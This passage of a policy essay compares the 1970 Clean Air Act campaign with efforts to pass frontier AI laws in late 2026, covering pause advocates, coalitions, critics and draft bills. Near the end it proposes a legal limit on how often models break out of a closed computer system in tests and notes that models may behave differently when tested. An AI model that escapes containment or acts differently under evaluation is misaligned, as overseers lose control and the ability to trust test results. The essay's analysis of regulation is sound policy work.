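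Insiders' gains have also proved fragile. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* notes that Trump rescinded the Biden administration's 2023 order on AI, and that the European Union was set to weaken and delay its AI Act. Supporters of a pause add that AI companies fought California's 2024 bill, and it failed, even though its demands were modest. A good reply is that California and Illinois later passed laws that at least one leading developer supported, and a pause would probably not have had such support.

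Some supporters of a pause cite NEPA as a precedent, because its reviews can hold up large projects for years and even a short delay would be valuable if dangerous AI is close. But NEPA is an awkward precedent for a public campaign, because the delays came from a clause most members of Congress had barely noticed and from lawsuits brought by a few lawyers.

Felix De Simone, the organizing director of PauseAI US, began his career in environmental policy. He told Transformer that climate campaigning had taught him not to trust an industry or let it set the narrative. Muskie learned much the same from the car makers. Joseph Miller, who leads PauseAI UK, prefers the example of the British campaign against slavery, which combined lobbying in Parliament with growing popular support. But Parliament took 20 years to ban the slave trade after campaigners formed their committee in 1787, and full abolition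 took about three decades more. *The current AI strategic landscape*, an essay by a veteran of campaigns on climate and inequality, warns that struggles against companies and governments together are slow at best, and that there probably won't be enough time for them with AI.

### Building on jobs, children and data centers

Other campaigners want to start from the harms people already notice. Alex McCoy of Humans First, a political advocacy group, told Transformer that the AI safety movement can never match the industry's money and influence without allying with other constituencies. He expects the protests that matter to be about jobs, surveillance, children and data centers.

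John Sherman, who runs a nonprofit that warns the public about extinction, calls these issues "side roads" to his destination. He imagines a family in Ohio: the father is uneasy about AI at his office, a builder is putting up a data center behind the school, and nobody knows what the teenager does on ChatGPT. None of them needs an opinion about superintelligence to want controls on AI companies. *We are fighting a shared battle* argues that present and future harms come from the same few companies, so people worried about either should build a coalition against those companies' power.

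Survey evidence supports the tactic. *Notes from the other existential risk*, an essay by a climate campaigner, cites an Anthropic survey in which job loss was the most common worry, at 64 percent, and AI escaping human control was the least common, at 27 percent.

A remedy for one worry about AI may do nothing about another. Retraining displaced workers, for instance, would not make any model safer. A commenter on Transformer objected that losing control of an AI, where it acts against its overseers, is not an extension of losing jobs to it.

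Earth Day united separate causes, but Congress passed separate laws on air, water and wildlife, so its supporters did not have to share one bill. If an AI coalition works the same way, people who fear a catastrophe will still need their own bill, and their allies may lose interest once their own bills pass. The Senate has moved faster on data centers than on frontier models, which is an early sign of this.

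### Leicht's objections

Leicht argues that a popular movement needs a fixed demand and that AI safety cannot supply one. The campaign for Britain to leave the European Union united people with very different motives behind a single goal, and nobody could easily have redirected them to another. But useful AI policy changes as the technology does. For example, he thought a rule covering any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations had already become unworkable.

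A year later, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar used the same number in their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports that a new cabinet secretary would adjust it annually. The FRONTIER Act starts at 10²⁶, ten times higher, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

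The clean air law suggests that a movement can keep its goal while experts change how to reach it. The Earth Day crowds wanted clean air and left the emission limits to the Senate. When the deadlines proved too early, Congress postponed them and kept the health standards. Leicht anticipates this reply and argues that if the public asks only for "regulation", politicians can satisfy it with a law that does little for safety. Congress did roughly that with the Air Quality Act of 1967. He also points out that campaigners for safer roads can count deaths, while nobody can see whether the risk of extinction has fallen.

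Leicht also worries about credibility. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. Leicht thinks opposition to the ban worked because it looked genuine, and that senators could have dismissed it if AI safety donors had organized it. Earth Day is a strong counterexample. It began in a senator's office, but politicians took it seriously once millions of people had joined in. The AI protests of 2026 were far too small to overcome such suspicion. The elections also somewhat supported Leicht's view that a movement is unnecessary, since AI became important to many voters without one.

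Leicht also fears that the public will blame careful organizations for what radicals do. He accepts that moderates can benefit from a radical wing, but only if people can tell the two apart, and shared donors make that harder. The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy organization, faced this kind of problem with Sherman, its director of public engagement. It parted ways with him a little over two weeks after hiring him, over clips in which he called burning down the AI labs the "proper reaction" to the AI race. He later said he regretted the language.

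Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab, which studies protest, gave Transformer a counterexample. Insulate Britain made itself unpopular by blocking major roads, but her organization credits it with drawing attention to home insulation and so helping moderate groups win policy changes. The firebomb attack on Sam Altman's home in April 2026 was much worse than a roadblock, yet Illinois enacted its audit law less than three months later. Illinois legislators were already working on the issue, so the law's passage doesn't prove that the attack did no harm.

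Leicht recommends narrow groups that each speak for a particular constituency, rather than one movement. His model is Encode, a youth organization that has worked on laws against sexual images of children. Such groups are harder for others to take over. But environmentalists were organized in much the same way before 1970, and the environmental laws Congress passed then were mild.

### Lessons from other campaigns

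AI Impacts' *Advice for Activists from the History of Environmentalism* focuses more on how environmentalists later lost Republican support than on how they won their early laws. It mainly recommends seeking allies in both parties, even after a split begins. It also advises movements to stay out of unrelated disputes and to work on local issues, where party loyalty matters less. It warns against fighting for badly designed measures, such as the energy tax of 1993 and the Kyoto climate treaty of 1997, because each defeat gave opponents something to rally against.

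The bills for an environmental council that failed before NEPA did no visible damage, probably because few people were paying attention. A defeat is likely to do more harm once an issue is prominent, which is also when campaigners are most tempted to ask for everything they want.

The Sanders–Casar bill is risky by this standard. It would halt advanced AI development until a new federal department was fully staffed and had written its rules, and some violations would carry prison terms of up to 20 years. Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) presents the bill as a project of leading progressives. The bill's supporters could answer that it makes the other bills look moderate.

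AI Impacts may overestimate how much a movement can do to prevent a party split. It acknowledges that fossil fuel companies and conservative think tanks helped to cause the split over climate, and careful campaigners could not have stopped them. The advice is still worth following on AI, because the parties have not yet fully divided over it. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, plans to reintroduce a bill on safety plans, incident reports and whistleblowers.

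European protests against genetically modified (GM) crops are a closer precedent for a small movement than Earth Day. In the late 1990s, small groups of activists attracted heavy press coverage, large supermarkets dropped GM ingredients, and several governments banned crops that the European Union (EU) had approved. From about 1999, the EU approved no new GM crops for several years. Two of the events that alarmed the public, mad cow disease and the cloning of Dolly the sheep, had little to do with GM food. AI campaigners may therefore not need enormous crowds or a disaster caused by AI.

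But AI campaigners would need allies in power, and the European protesters against GM food had Green parties in several governments. Those protesters also had an easier task. A new GM crop needed official approval, so governments could stop it by doing nothing. No federal statute requires approval for a new AI model, so companies can release one unless Congress acts. Shoppers also gave up very little when they refused GM food, while many people use AI every day.

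### Eight conditions compared

| Condition | In 1970 | For AI in late 2026 | Effect on a campaign for frontier AI laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible local harm | Smog, oily beaches, dirty rivers | Data centers, but few visible harms from frontier models | Hurts |
| Rival national politicians who want the issue | Nixon and Muskie | Mostly Democrats competing with one another | Hurts |
| Bills ready | Yes, and senators strengthened them | Several, some without full text | Helps |
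| Support in both parties | Nearly unanimous votes | Some Republican sponsors, but Trump opposes regulation | Hurts, though less than on climate |
| Industry | Powerful but poorly organized | Well funded but divided | Mixed |
| Outsiders' right to enforce the law | Citizen suits in the air law | None in Illinois; limited proposals in Congress | Hurts |
| Time available | Years | Possibly much less | Hurts slow campaigns |
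| National law sufficient | Largely | Only partly | Hurts |

The 1970 law addressed the most visible harm, so a voter who hated smog had reason to support limits on car exhaust. Objecting to a data center gives a voter no similar reason to support tests for frontier models. Landes, in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, cites a count of about 45 local measures on data centers in November, of which some 33 restrictive ones passed, fewer than the 40 or more that Crowell & Moring report. The main complaints were about utility bills, noise and strain on infrastructure. The Hugging Face break-in was closer to what the frontier bills address, but it caused no harm as visible as a dirty beach. *Notes from the other existential risk* argues that a crisis changes policy only when there is also a disruptive movement and ideas ready to use, and that AI governance lacks the movement.

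The largest difference from 1970 is probably the lack of a rivalry like that between Nixon and Muskie. Democrats have begun competing to propose stricter AI rules. Abdul El-Sayed, the incoming senator from Michigan, built on the Sanders–Casar bill with a framework that would also ban AI systems from designing more capable ones. Representative Ro Khanna reportedly plans to propose criminal penalties for employees who deploy unauthorized systems. But this competition doesn't force Trump to match them, as Muskie's popularity forced Nixon to make proposals of his own. Trump cannot run again, so his views on the issue may matter less as 2028 approaches. If a leading Republican candidate then decides that strict AI rules win votes, the dilemma of 1970 could return.

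Support in both parties is stronger than Trump's position suggests. The FRONTIER Act had 11 cosponsors from both parties by mid-November, and the House's new AI safety caucus has a Republican among its three chairs. Some safety advocates have accepted weaker bills to get such agreement. When Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte released their joint draft in June, a safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

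The AI industry has put far more money into this fight than car makers did in 1970, but Anthropic has funded the other side, and trade groups have lost several contests over state laws. Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law in 2026 even though the Computer & Communications Industry Association, which represents technology companies, asked him to veto it. AI companies have one advantage that polluters lacked. *Notes from the other existential risk* observes that nobody claimed fossil fuels would cure cancer, while people expect large benefits from AI.

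The speed of AI development affects both what a campaign should ask for and how fast it must work. The clean air law followed years of work in Muskie's subcommittee and gave car makers several more years to comply. Fiefia told the panel Keith covered that even three years "is a lifetime in AI". A movement that needs a decade to grow could be too late, but a law passed early could quickly become obsolete. Such a law would need a way to update its technical limits.

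Foreign competition weakens the comparison further. The 1970 limits applied to any new car sold in the United States, including imports, and most American smog came from American sources. A federal AI law could cover foreign models sold in the country, but not a dangerous model trained and used abroad. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* reports that the Sanders–Casar bill also calls for international agreements. Congress could act sooner by restricting chip exports. Lau and colleagues report that House leaders of both parties supported adding tighter restrictions on sales to China to the year-end defense bill. Such controls could slow foreign developers but would not make their models safer.

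The conditions of 1970 give more support to campaigning for a particular bill than to raising general alarm about AI. Public concern about AI is already considerable, and a larger movement could raise it further, but that concern would be much less useful without a Republican who stood to gain from it.

### What a peak in January 2027 would require

If a serious AI incident pushed public attention to its peak next month, just as the new Congress met, members would want to pass something quickly. The easiest thing to pass would be a power that officials didn't have to use. For example, the original FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk", as Crowell & Moring explain. A Secretary who disliked regulation could avoid acting by never finding such a risk. Billings and Jorling objected to the word "may" in 1970 for the same reason.

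A law on the 1970 model would set a limit and a date. Suppose tests in which a model could try to break out of a closed computer system show that the best current models do so in 20 of every 1,000 runs. Congress could then write:

*From 1 January 2029, no developer shall release or internally deploy a covered model unless an independent tester has found that it breaks out in fewer than 2 of every 1,000 runs.*

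That is a 90 percent cut, as with car exhaust. A tester could check it with a known margin of error. A model whose true rate was 2 in 1,000 would get through 1,500 runs without a single escape only about 5 percent of the time, because

(1 − 0.002)¹⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

If a model made no escapes in 1,500 test runs, it would very probably meet the limit. This assumes that the runs are independent and that the model behaves in tests as it does in use, which is a much bigger assumption for an AI system than for a car. A single test would also miss other dangers, such as help with biological weapons. Congress would therefore need to require the regulator to add tests by fixed dates, and to protect the regulator's power to tighten them.

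No text like this seems to have been ready in late 2026. The revised FRONTIER Act has no binding safety standards, and Trahan had published only a summary of it by 29 November. Supporters would have to draft such a text before public attention peaked, because Nixon's proposal took more than ten months to become law in 1970 and attention today may last only weeks. While attention lasted, they could try to get a recorded vote on the limit itself. Members who had voted for the limit in January would find it harder to drop it quietly in negotiations that autumn.

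The sponsor would need to control a committee, as Muskie did, have a Republican partner like Howard Baker, and be willing to lose the bill rather than accept an open-ended delay. Senator Josh Hawley is one possible partner, since he and the Democrat Chris Murphy have a bill to make AI developers liable for hacking by their agents. But one partner would not bring enough votes to end debate. Trump's current executive order also rules out mandatory licensing before release, according to The Standard, so he would have to change his position to sign a bill that required it.

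A bargain over state laws might attract some of the missing votes. CCIA estimates that a single national rule would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, though Broadband Breakfast notes that the estimate rests on the association's own assumptions. AI companies might accept a binding test in return for such a rule, much as car makers accepted federal limits in the 1960s. A serious drawback is that states could no longer act first if the federal test proved too weak. Trahan's revision lets stronger state laws stand, which protects safety but gives companies less reason to support the bill.

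Finally, outsiders would need a right to enforce the law. The bill could let them sue a developer for releasing a model that hadn't passed the test, or a regulator for missing a deadline, and recover their legal costs if they win. Hawley and Murphy's bill and Trahan's CLAIM Act would also create rights to sue, but over hacking incidents, usually after the damage has happened.

Copying the 1970 citizen-suit provision might not be enough, because the Supreme Court now requires plaintiffs to show that the violation injured them personally. Someone who breathes dirty air can do that more easily than someone who fears a future catastrophe. Congress could let state attorneys general sue too, since they would probably have a stronger claim. It could also require developers to get a license before release, as Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would. Then a developer would have to wait if the regulator did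 nothing, and opponents could challenge a careless approval in court, as they did at Storm King.
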